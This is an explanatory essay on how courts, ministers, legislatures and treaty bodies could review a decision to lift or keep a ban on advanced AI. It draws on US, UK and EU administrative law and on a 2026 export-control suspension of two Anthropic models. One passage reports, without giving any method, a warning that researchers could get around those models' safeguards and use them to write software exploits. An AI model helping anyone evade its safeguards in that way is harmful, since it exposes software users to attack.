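# Appeal and judicial review of decisions to lift or retain an AI ban

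## The decision, its possible errors and the ways to challenge it

An AI ban is a law or treaty that forbids people to build or run a particular kind of AI. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work) or general autonomous AI (systems that can do most tasks a person can and work on them for long periods without supervision).

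If a legislature or a group of states adopted an AI ban, somebody would later have to decide whether it may end. One call for a prohibition, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio support, would keep the ban in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can go ahead safely, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who judges whether these conditions are met. The passage appears in the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from the Vermont senator Bernie Sanders.

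The certifying body is whoever decides whether to lift the ban, which may be an agency, a minister, a legislature or a treaty organ. It can end the ban, keep it, or end it for only one class of systems. A lifting decision ends the ban in whole or in part. A retention decision leaves it in force. Failing to decide also counts as a retention decision, since a ban without an end date continues by default. Ending the ban for only one class is both a lifting and a retention decision, so it is likely to draw objections from opposite sides.

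No such ban is in force. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reported on December 2 that the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. The British counterpart is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The most detailed treaty text is an example drafted by a research group. No court or council has therefore reviewed a decision to lift or keep an AI ban of this sort, and the evidence on how a review would go comes by analogy from other bans and moratoria, from trade and environmental disputes, and from the first US restrictions on AI models in 2026. The analogies are good on procedure,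 because a judge handles an agency's refusal in much the same way whatever the agency regulates. They are weaker on the stakes, because courts have seldom had to review a permit that one side thinks could lead to human extinction.

### Three legal forms

A decision to lift a ban can be an order by an agency or minister, a statute, or a vote of a treaty body. The form of the decision largely determines where an objector can challenge it.

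Besides banning superintelligence, the US bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers would then need the regulator's final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Rules and approvals of this kind are ordinary agency action, which can be challenged in US courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024) sets out the default rules, which date from 1946. A person, firm or organisation harmed by an agency's action may ask a federal court to review it, and the Supreme Court presumes that Congress wants such review to be available.

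The Act does not cover Congress, and the Supreme Court has held that it does not cover the President either. An objector can therefore use the Act if the head of the new regulator signs the lifting decision, but needs another ground, such as the Constitution, if the statute has the President sign it on the same evidence. Congress can also change these defaults by writing into the ban that no court may review the decision, or by naming a particular court to review it.

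A statute is much harder to challenge in court. Under the data center bill, for example, construction could not resume until Congress had passed laws providing, among other things, for federal review of AI products before release, and until one of those laws "expressly terminates" the moratorium. In practice, these conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could end the moratorium with a one-line act and ignore the other requirements. An objector could then argue that the new act was unconstitutional, but not that Congress had misread the safety evidence. British courts have even less power to intervene, since they cannot annul an Act of Parliament.

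The treaty form is the least familiar. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants superintelligence development stopped, describes a draft agreement. A council of member states, at first the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent and could also arbitrate disputes. A national court has no general power to annul such a council's vote. A charity or company would have no seat on the council and would have to persuade a government to take up its case.

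Decisions that lift a ban will not always be called that. Bans of this kind depend on definitions and thresholds, such as the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model. A technical body that raises the threshold lifts the ban for every system between the old figure and the new one, perhaps without any public debate. Lifting a ban can also take more than one decision. If a treaty and a national law both forbid a class of systems, a vote of the treaty body frees nobody until the national law changes, and that change requires an order or a statute, which people can challenge domestically.

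### Two errors

The certifying body can go wrong by lifting the ban too early or by keeping it too long.

Lifting the ban too early could put everyone at risk, including people in countries that had no say in the decision. MIRI believes that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it. On that view, no later ruling could correct the error.

The harm from keeping a ban too long is more scattered. Developers lose sales and investors lose money. Patients may wait longer for treatments that the forbidden systems would have helped to find. Casar himself, while presenting his bill, spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. A ban that is too broad does the same kind of harm from its first day. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues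 that the US bill is too broad because, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would forbid.

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that a class of systems is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss if it is dangerous and the ban ends, and *D* the loss from keeping the ban on a class that was safe all along. Lifting has the lower expected loss when

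*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when *p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*).

If *L* is 99 times *D*, the certifying body should lift the ban only when it puts the chance of danger below 1 percent. If *L* is a million times *D*, the chance has to be below about one in a million, and it is hard to imagine a test of an AI system that could show that. Two honest people can agree on *p* from the same test results and still disagree on the decision because they weigh the losses differently. Sanders made his own weighting plain in December, when he told the Senate that the experts' fears were perhaps misplaced, but "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

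The formula is crude because it treats the choice as one that happens once. A certifying body that keeps the ban can look again next year with better evidence, which is an argument for waiting. But *D* grows with each year of waiting, and lifting the ban later cannot help people who have already died for want of a treatment. Still, the formula separates two questions that a reviewing judge would want to keep apart. A court can at least examine whether the evidence supports the agency's figure for *p*. How much worse one error is than the other is a question of values, and the case for judges answering it is much weaker.

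Courts usually require a challenger to have standing, the legal right to bring the case, which usually rests on a particular injury or interest. A company that the ban keeps out of a market can point to a lost contract and its value, but someone who fears that the ban ended too soon can point only to a risk that has not come about and that everyone shares. The rules therefore tend to favour people harmed by the less drastic error, keeping a ban too long.

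### Appeal, review and disputes between states

In a merits appeal, the reviewing body may replace the original decision with its own. In England, for example, a planning inspector who hears a builder's appeal decides afresh whether the house should be built. A merits appeal against a decision on an AI ban would require a second body to decide the safety question. That body would need the staff and access to test AI systems, or at least to understand the test results. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the British draft, gives ministers wide powers to make regulations but includes no merits appeal and no clause on how the ban might end.

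Judicial review is narrower than an appeal, because the court asks whether the decision was lawful, reasoned and fairly made, not whether it was the best one. In the American version that the Congressional Research Service describes, judges normally work from the file the agency had when it decided. They ask whether the agency examined the relevant data, gave a satisfactory explanation, kept within its powers and followed the required procedure. They decide for themselves what the statute means. On facts and judgement calls they show deference, which means that they give weight to the agency's judgement, and they may not substitute their own. The challenger generally also has to show that the agency's mistake did some harm.

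An agency's failure to act can also be challenged. A court can compel an agency to take a particular step that the law requires if the agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed it, but the court cannot dictate the content. If the US bill became law with a deadline for the new regulator's rules and the regulator missed it, a developer could get an order requiring the regulator to issue rules, but those rules might still keep its product off the market.

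Challengers generally have six years to sue the US government. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Corner Post*, that period starts when the agency's action injures the challenger, even if the agency acted long before. A company founded ten years after a rule took effect may therefore still be able to challenge it. Unless Congress set a shorter limit, a rule that ended an AI ban could stay open to challenge for as long as it kept injuring new people.

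Disputes between states are instead about whether one state has broken a promise to another, usually one made in a treaty. The ruling comes from a standing court, the treaty's own council or a dispute panel, which is a small group of adjudicators who sit only for that case. The states must have consented to the forum, either in the treaty or for that dispute. If no treaty covers the matter, a government that objects to its neighbour's decision to lift a ban is mostly left with diplomacy.

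A challenger who wins may get one of several remedies. Annulment cancels the decision. Remand sends it back to the body that made it, to decide again with better reasons. A declaration states what the law is, or that someone broke it, without ordering anything. A stay comes earlier and suspends the decision until the challenge is over.

Much of what a lawsuit can achieve depends on whether the ban continues or expires by default. If it continues until lifted, a court that annuls a decision to lift it restores the ban. A developer who gets a refusal to lift annulled wins only a second hearing, because the statute or treaty that created the ban still applies. Annulment frees the developer only where a restriction must be renewed to stay in force, as with the emergency directions in the British draft, which lapse after at most six months unless the minister renews them.

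### A running example

Suppose a ban on general autonomous AI has been in force for some years. On day 0 the certifying body finds that developers may build one class of autonomous systems, Class A, which covers systems that plan and run laboratory experiments by themselves. The finding is based on test results, some of which the body keeps secret for security reasons. Firms that have the chips ready can start training on day 1.

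Three parties object to the decision. A safety charity thinks the tests prove too little and wants the ban on Class A restored, ideally before anyone finishes training a system. A developer of Class B systems, which write and operate software by themselves and remain banned, argues that its products did as well as Class A on the same tests. It does not dispute the finding on Class A. A foreign state, whose people would also be affected by any accident but had no part in the decision, wants the ban restored or at least a ruling that ending it was a breach. Where each party can bring its challenge depends on the form of the decision.

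| Objector | Order by an agency or minister | Statute | Vote of a treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety charity | Domestic court, if it has standing | Constitutional or human-rights claim only | No direct route; can contest its own government's measures at home |
| Developer of Class B | Domestic court, against the refusal or the delay | Constitutional or human-rights claim, for instance over unequal treatment | No direct route; can contest its own government's measures at home |
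| Foreign state | A claim under a treaty, if one covers the matter; otherwise diplomacy | A claim under a treaty, if one covers the matter; otherwise diplomacy | The treaty's own dispute procedure, if the state is a member |

### Four positions on the last word

Some would give the final decision to independent courts, because a body that can end or keep a ban should not also judge whether it used that power lawfully. Others would leave it with ministers or legislatures, who answer to voters for the risks a country runs. A third group would give it to the treaty's own council, because they think the states that agreed to the ban should settle among themselves when it ends. A fourth would prefer an independent international tribunal, so that a state exposed to another's mistake can get a ruling from judges neither state controls.

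## The case for review by independent courts

Companies that have already bought the chips have a great deal to gain if an AI ban ends, and they will lobby the officials who decide whether to lift it. A minister may want to announce that the ban is over before an election or before a rival country acts. A government that has fallen out with one developer may keep that developer's systems banned out of spite while lifting the ban on a competitor's.

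People who want courts to have the final say think that officials take more care when they expect to defend their reasons to a judge they cannot remove. Government lawyers check the draft decision for weaknesses. Staff scientists who disagree put their objections in writing, where the other side's lawyers may find them. On this view, most of the benefit comes from bad decisions that officials never make, which makes it hard to measure. A judge who understands AI less well than the agency does can still notice that the agency called a safety test conclusive when the people who ran it did not.

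*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns of favouritism and spite. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published it after the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models off the market. The paper argues that the White House now decides, under rules it has not published, which advanced models companies may release and who gets them early. In theory, the administration could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

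The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. But it wants every restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, whichever legal power the government used. Applying the same conditions to every power is sensible, because the government could otherwise choose the statute with the weakest review. The override would let politicians rather than judges make the final decision, and it would be hard to use. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by resolution alone, so an override would need a new law, which the president could veto. The proposal also covers only restrictions, so it offers nothing to someone who thinks the government released a model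 too early.

The Center for American Progress's distrust comes partly from an earlier dispute. The think tank notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and that the administration was fighting in the federal courts to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A developer in that position would want a judge to consider whether a new restriction had more to do with the dispute than with the model.

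### Safeguards from free-speech law

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) bases its case for court review on a different ground, constitutional free speech law. Scher works at MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, so the argument does not come from people who want weak AI regulators.

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before anyone can hear or read it, and American judges presume that such measures are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect the algorithms that train a model, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not its weights, the vast set of numbers that instruct the machine. If the protection does apply, a licensing scheme for releasing models would be what they call an administrative prior restraint. The Supreme Court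 has allowed these, in cases about film censors and parade permits among others, when the scheme has four safeguards:

1. clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
2. prompt decisions;
3. access to judicial review;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A court would not require the safeguards if it thought the scheme was content-neutral and regulated only the time, place and manner of speech.

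A ban is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a licensing scheme. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on development would come close to a classic prior restraint, which the government may impose only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal district court barred a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb after finding that the government had met this standard. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for treating a speculative risk, even an existential one, as meeting the standard. A developer might therefore have a constitutional case against an AI ban even if Congress had written it.

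The fourth safeguard, which requires the government to justify each refusal, conflicts with a ban that lasts until someone shows that the systems are safe. If the tests on Class B in the running example are inconclusive, the ban would keep Class B illegal, but the safeguard would require the government to allow it. The burden of proof decides the case whenever nobody can estimate *p*, the probability that the class is dangerous, and with AI that may be most of the time. The safeguards also protect only the applicant. Nobody is restraining the charity's speech, so a review system based only on free-speech law would cover decisions to retain a ban but not decisions to lift one.

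### The steps of an American case

The charity would have to rely on administrative law instead. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) sets out the stages.

A court will hear the charity's challenge only after final agency action, which means that the agency has finished deciding and its decision changes somebody's legal position. The finding of day 0 qualifies because it lets developers of Class A start training on day 1, but a draft test report does not. Advice to the president may not qualify either, so if a ban statute left the decision to the president, courts might also be unable to review the certifying body's findings.

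The statute must also give judges a standard to apply. If Congress let the regulator end the ban whenever it saw fit, a court could conclude that Congress had left the decision entirely to the regulator and refuse to review it, although the Congressional Research Service notes that judges rarely do this. "Broad scientific consensus", the condition in the Senate's data center bill, is vague, but a judge could apply it. "Strong public buy-in" would be harder to apply because judges would have to interpret opinion polls.

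Next the agency hands over its file, known as the record, which includes public comments. The charity therefore needs to get its evidence into the record before day 0. If it does, the agency has to address that evidence. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one comment adequately.

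Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, not better arguments its lawyers think of during the lawsuit. The court asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. Judges are often especially deferential on scientific predictions. If the explanation is inadequate, the court usually annuls the decision or sends it back to the agency.

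### The seat belt case

The four failings come from a Supreme Court case about car safety. The case is a good model for reviewing a decision to lift an AI ban because it also involved an agency withdrawing a safety rule.

In 1977 the US Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any effort on their part. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new secretary and with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA withdrew the rule before it took effect. It had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them that way. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that more people would wear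 belts, and the rule would cost about $1 billion. Insurers challenged the withdrawal in court.

In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, carmakers argued that courts should review the withdrawal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to make one. White (1983), writing for the Court, rejected this because the car safety statute treated making and revoking a standard alike, and because an agency that revokes a rule is reversing its own earlier judgement. Any presumption was "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record" rather than against regulation.

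NHTSA lost mainly because its statement did not discuss requiring airbags. The agency still thought airbags effective, so requiring them was the obvious response if detachable belts were no use. All nine justices held this omission against it, but they split five to four on the belts. White thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia: a driver who reattaches an automatic belt once stays protected on every later trip, while a manual belt needs fastening each time. The four dissenters found the agency's explanation poor but adequate.

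The Court's discussion of uncertainty bears most directly on AI. An agency may withdraw a safety rule because it seriously doubts that the rule works, even without direct evidence that it fails. But the agency cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty". It must explain what the evidence shows and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency changing its policy needs good reasons for the new policy but need not prove it better than the old one.

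What happened next is some of the better evidence that review changes how officials work. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, written for a later stage of the dispute, the Transportation Department compiled a "massive" record after the remand. In 1984 it restored the rule the insurers had sued to keep, in essentially the same form. It still did not require airbags in every car, an option NHTSA had ignored when it withdrew the rule, but this time it gave reasons, including a cost of $320 a car and public fears that the bags would go off by accident. An appeals court accepted those reasons in 1986. Carmakers had to start complying in September 1986, four years after the date that applied when NHTSA withdrew the rule. The withdrawal caused most of that delay, but without the lawsuit there might have been no rule at all.

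The charity would argue against the Class A finding in the same way. Suppose the certifying body relied on tests in sealed laboratories, and the charity had pointed out in its comments that developers would sell the systems to customers who had no such laboratory. If the decision does not answer that point, the body has ignored an important aspect of the problem. If the ban already allowed supervised projects under licence, the body would also be repeating NHTSA's mistake if it ended the ban on Class A without explaining why licences were not enough. If the body discussed both points and the charity only disagrees with its conclusions, the charity will probably lose.

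Winning in court would help the charity more, at least at first, than it helped the insurers, because a developer can halt a training run the same day. In 1982 NHTSA told the appeals court that carmakers could not realistically comply before September 1985. A win would probably help less if the system had already been finished and copied.

The 1984 rule also had a trigger that would end it automatically if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed suitable seat belt laws. New York and the insurers challenged the trigger, but the appeals court held that their challenge was premature, because too few states had passed such laws and the trigger might never operate. A similar trigger in an AI ban could leave almost no time for review. If the certifying body announced that the ban on Class A would end as soon as a system passed a certain test, a court might refuse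 to hear the charity's challenge until a system passed, and training could begin the next day.

Officials may also try to get rid of a rule without giving reasons, by siding with the people suing over it. When Republican states and business groups challenged a Biden-era rule on soot, the Trump administration also asked the court to annul it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, refused both the challengers and the administration, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. A government that tried to end an AI ban by deliberately losing a developer's lawsuit could meet the same obstacle.

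### Refusals and delays

The developer of Class B has no decision on lifting the ban to challenge, but it can file a petition for rulemaking, a formal request that an agency make, change or repeal a rule. Any interested person may file one, and the agency has to give its reasons if it refuses.

The leading case on refusals began in 1999, when environmental groups petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the power and that using it would be unwise anyway. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* the Supreme Court (2007) held, by five votes to four, that courts can review such a refusal, though the review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The EPA still lost, because the statute required it to regulate if, in its judgement, the gases endangered public health or welfare, and it had not formed that judgement. It had instead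 pointed to voluntary programmes, the president's negotiations with developing countries and the drawbacks of a piecemeal approach. The Court said it had neither the expertise nor the authority to assess these policies, but that they had nothing to do with whether the gases were harmful.

Justice Antonin Scalia (2007), dissenting, wrote that the majority had left the agency to choose among three options. It could find that the gases were dangerous, find that they were not, or reasonably explain why it could not or would not decide. The D.C. Circuit then annulled the agency's refusal and sent the matter back (*Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2007). The EPA found in 2009 that the gases were dangerous, ten years after the petition.

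For the developer of Class B, this amounts to a right to an answer based on the statute's criteria. If safety is the only criterion in the ban statute and the regulator refuses because ending the ban would weaken its hand in talks with China, a court should annul the refusal. But the Supreme Court also said that an agency may decline to judge if the scientific uncertainty is profound enough and the agency says so. An AI safety regulator could often say so honestly. The developer is also in a weaker position than the environmental groups if the statute provides that the regulator "may" end the ban, because the groups relied on a statute that used "shall".

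Courts therefore apply the full seat belt test to a decision to lift a ban, and a more lenient one to a refusal to lift it. This works against the advantage developers have under the rules on standing, which let them get into court more easily than charities. A charity challenging a decision to lift may never get a hearing, but if it does, it has a stronger case than a developer, which will struggle to overturn a refusal.

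This protection may not cover a regulator that stops enforcing the ban. Courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against a particular party, unless the statute gives guidelines for enforcement. A regulator could leave the ban in law but never act against firms that train Class A systems. The ban would be over in practice, and the charity would have no decision to challenge in court. Drafters who want courts to be able to review such inaction should write enforcement duties into the ban.

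If the regulator never answers the developer's petition, the developer can sue over unreasonable delay. Judges weigh factors the D.C. Circuit listed in *TRAC v. FCC* (1984), including any deadline in the statute, the agency's competing priorities and whether human health is at stake. Without a deadline, these suits are hard to win, and an agency can go many years without acting. The D.C. Circuit is now considering two environmental groups' claim that the EPA has broken the law by declining for 25 years to set standards for all types of incinerators, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*.

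### Britain and the European Union

British judges can annul a minister's regulations and directions, which are the main tools in ControlAI's draft bill. Lord Diplock gave the usual list of grounds in a 1984 case about trade unions at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A minister acts unlawfully by misunderstanding or exceeding the power (illegality), following an unfair procedure (procedural impropriety), or making a decision so unreasonable that no sensible person could have made it (irrationality). Irrationality is harder to establish than its American counterpart. British ministers also have no general duty to give reasons, although particular statutes impose one and judges sometimes require reasons out of fairness. The insurers' best argument in the seat belt case, that the agency never mentioned airbags alone in its statement, would therefore be weaker in a British court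 unless the ban required a reasoned decision.

British cases do start sooner. A challenger must act promptly, within three months at the latest, and needs the court's permission to proceed. Even if the challenger proves an error, the judge must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without it. Since 2022, the judge has also been able to delay an annulment to give the minister time to repair the decision.

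The EU's treaties allow broader review in one respect, because the Court of Justice can annul legislation as well as executive decisions. The grounds are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or other EU law, and misuse of powers (using a power for a purpose it was not meant to serve). A developer that suspects retaliation would naturally rely on this last ground. EU institutions must also state reasons for their acts, and a court can annul an act that lacks them. Applicants have two months to sue. Member states can do so without showing any particular interest, but private parties face strict rules on standing.

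A challenger can contest inaction through a separate claim, the action for failure to act. The challenger must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not taken a position within two months, the challenger has two more months to sue. The claim generally ends if the institution gives a clear answer, even an unwelcome one.

The EU's AI Act shows how these rules would fit a list of banned practices. As adopted in 2024, it forbids certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation, and requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list needs amending. The Commission reports its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, but only new legislation can change the list. If the Commission skipped its yearly assessment, a member state could bring an action for failure to act. If the Commission reported that no change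 was needed, the member state would have little to challenge. A private developer would be in an even weaker position, because the Commission has no duty to report to it.

The AI Act gives the Court of Justice more power over some fines than ordinary judicial review would. When the Commission fines a provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Court has unlimited jurisdiction and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This is in effect a merits appeal of the penalty, but it doesn't cover whether a practice should stay banned.

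### Whether lawsuits slow regulation down

The usual objection to court review is that it makes regulation slow and rigid. An agency that expects a lawsuit spends years gathering evidence to defend its rule, then leaves the rule alone because changing it would mean starting again. American lawyers call this ossification. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) argued that it had happened to NHTSA, which after early defeats in court moved away from writing safety standards and towards recalling defective cars. But Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined several decades of federal rulemaking and found little sign that agencies in general had become slow or had stopped making rules.

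Even a modest delay could matter in AI. Mark and Scher add up the time needed to issue an important federal rule. The White House may take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment (or 180 if the rule is complex), and the White House may take up to another 90 days to review the final text. Together, these steps can take 240 days, or 360 for a complex rule, not counting drafting time. A regulator that wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies needs a separate approval, which involves 208 days of steps before a final 60-day review. Mark and Scher expect AI methods to change faster than this and want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of the procedure.

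None of those steps takes place in a courtroom. Congress could drop the comment period and keep judicial review, which Mark and Scher seem to intend, since it is one of their four safeguards. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and by one official count that Mark and Scher cite, about a third of federal rules came out without advance notice. Judges upheld one such rule, on pilots' licences, which the government issued in 2003 in response to the September 11 attacks. But a single district judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport during the pandemic, partly because the agency had misused the exception. Judicial review also affects procedure, since agencies write long records partly because judges send back short ones.

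A regulator that is slow to lift a ban holds up useful products, while one that is slow to tighten it may leave dangerous systems outside the ban, for example by not lowering a computing threshold after developers learn to get more from less computing power. Fear of litigation could cause both kinds of delay, so the objection does not come only from people who want the ban to end.

Courts can also cause delay themselves. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding on greenhouse gases that had followed from *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and the first challenge reached the D.C. Circuit within days. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that an order in April set deadlines only for preliminary motions. By mid-August the court had still set no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both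 sources are hostile to climate regulation, and Menton's suspicion that the judges are stalling until a new president takes office in 2029 is speculation. But the incentive he describes is real, because courts often dismiss a case once the government withdraws the decision at issue. A lawsuit challenging a government's decision to lift an AI ban might therefore end without a ruling on whether the decision was lawful if the case outlasted that government.

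## The case for leaving the last word to ministers or legislatures

People who would keep judges out of the decision argue that the best evidence on whether a class of AI systems is dangerous may come from spies, or from tests whose results would teach a reader how to misuse the system. A government cannot publish such evidence, and a judge who sees only the public part of the file could annul a sound decision. The danger may also grow faster than a court can hear a case. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes an interview in which Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, called the gap between the threats from AI and the country's preparedness "untenable". Sobel has also asked the government to treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and British and American judges have usually given the executive wide discretion on national security.

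Justice Robert Jackson made the argument from expertise in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), when the US Supreme Court refused to review the President's choice of airline for an overseas route. He thought judges lacked the secret reports behind such decisions and the aptitude to assess the decisions themselves, which involved "large elements of prophecy". A finding that an AI system will stay under control once thousands of firms are running it is also largely a prediction.

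The last argument is that whoever makes the choice should answer to voters. In a note on the September 11 attacks, added to a 2001 British deportation ruling, Lord Hoffmann wrote that people will accept the consequences of security decisions only from those they have elected and can remove. The findings of the U.S. Senate data center bill quote a 2023 open letter's statement that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Federal judges are also unelected, and they have no special claim to decide how much risk a country should accept.

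The arguments from secrecy and speed support leaving the decision to a minister, who can act in a day on secret evidence. The argument from accountability better supports a legislature, which is slower but debates in public.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from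 American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the company regarded the weaknesses as minor and common to other models.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg printed it four days later.

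The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd because the regulation covers a fixed set of countries while the letter covered every foreigner, and because Lutnick did not explain which military use he feared.

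It is also doubtful that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by distillation, which means sending it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the regulations do not treat showing compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

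Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5 only. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

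In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said the risk assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

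The suspension supports the claim that ministers can act fast, since one letter took two models off the market the same day. It gives weaker support to the claim that they are accountable. Voters cannot remove Lutnick, who is an appointee, and members of Congress questioned Kessler only after the controls had ended. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Some observers suspected that it had singled out Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce could have answered that suspicion by publishing its reasons, as Just Security suggested at the time.

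The withdrawal on June 30 is the closest thing so far to a decision to lift an AI ban, although the controls covered only two products. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Anthropic had fixed the weakness, Commerce had decided it was never serious, or Commerce had simply got the promises it wanted. The published conditions cover the company's future conduct and include no finding that the models were safe. A charity that wanted to contest the withdrawal would have had almost nothing on which to base its case.

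Some restrictions leave even less to contest, because a company that gives in to a government request has no order to challenge in court. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release.

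Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

### What the Export Control Reform Act leaves for the courts

The sort of review that undid the withdrawal of the seat belt rule does not apply to export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts functions carried out under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to take public comments and the chapter on judicial review. So Commerce does not have to answer objections, and a court cannot annul its decision as arbitrary and capricious. The exemption covers decisions to remove a control as well as decisions to impose one.

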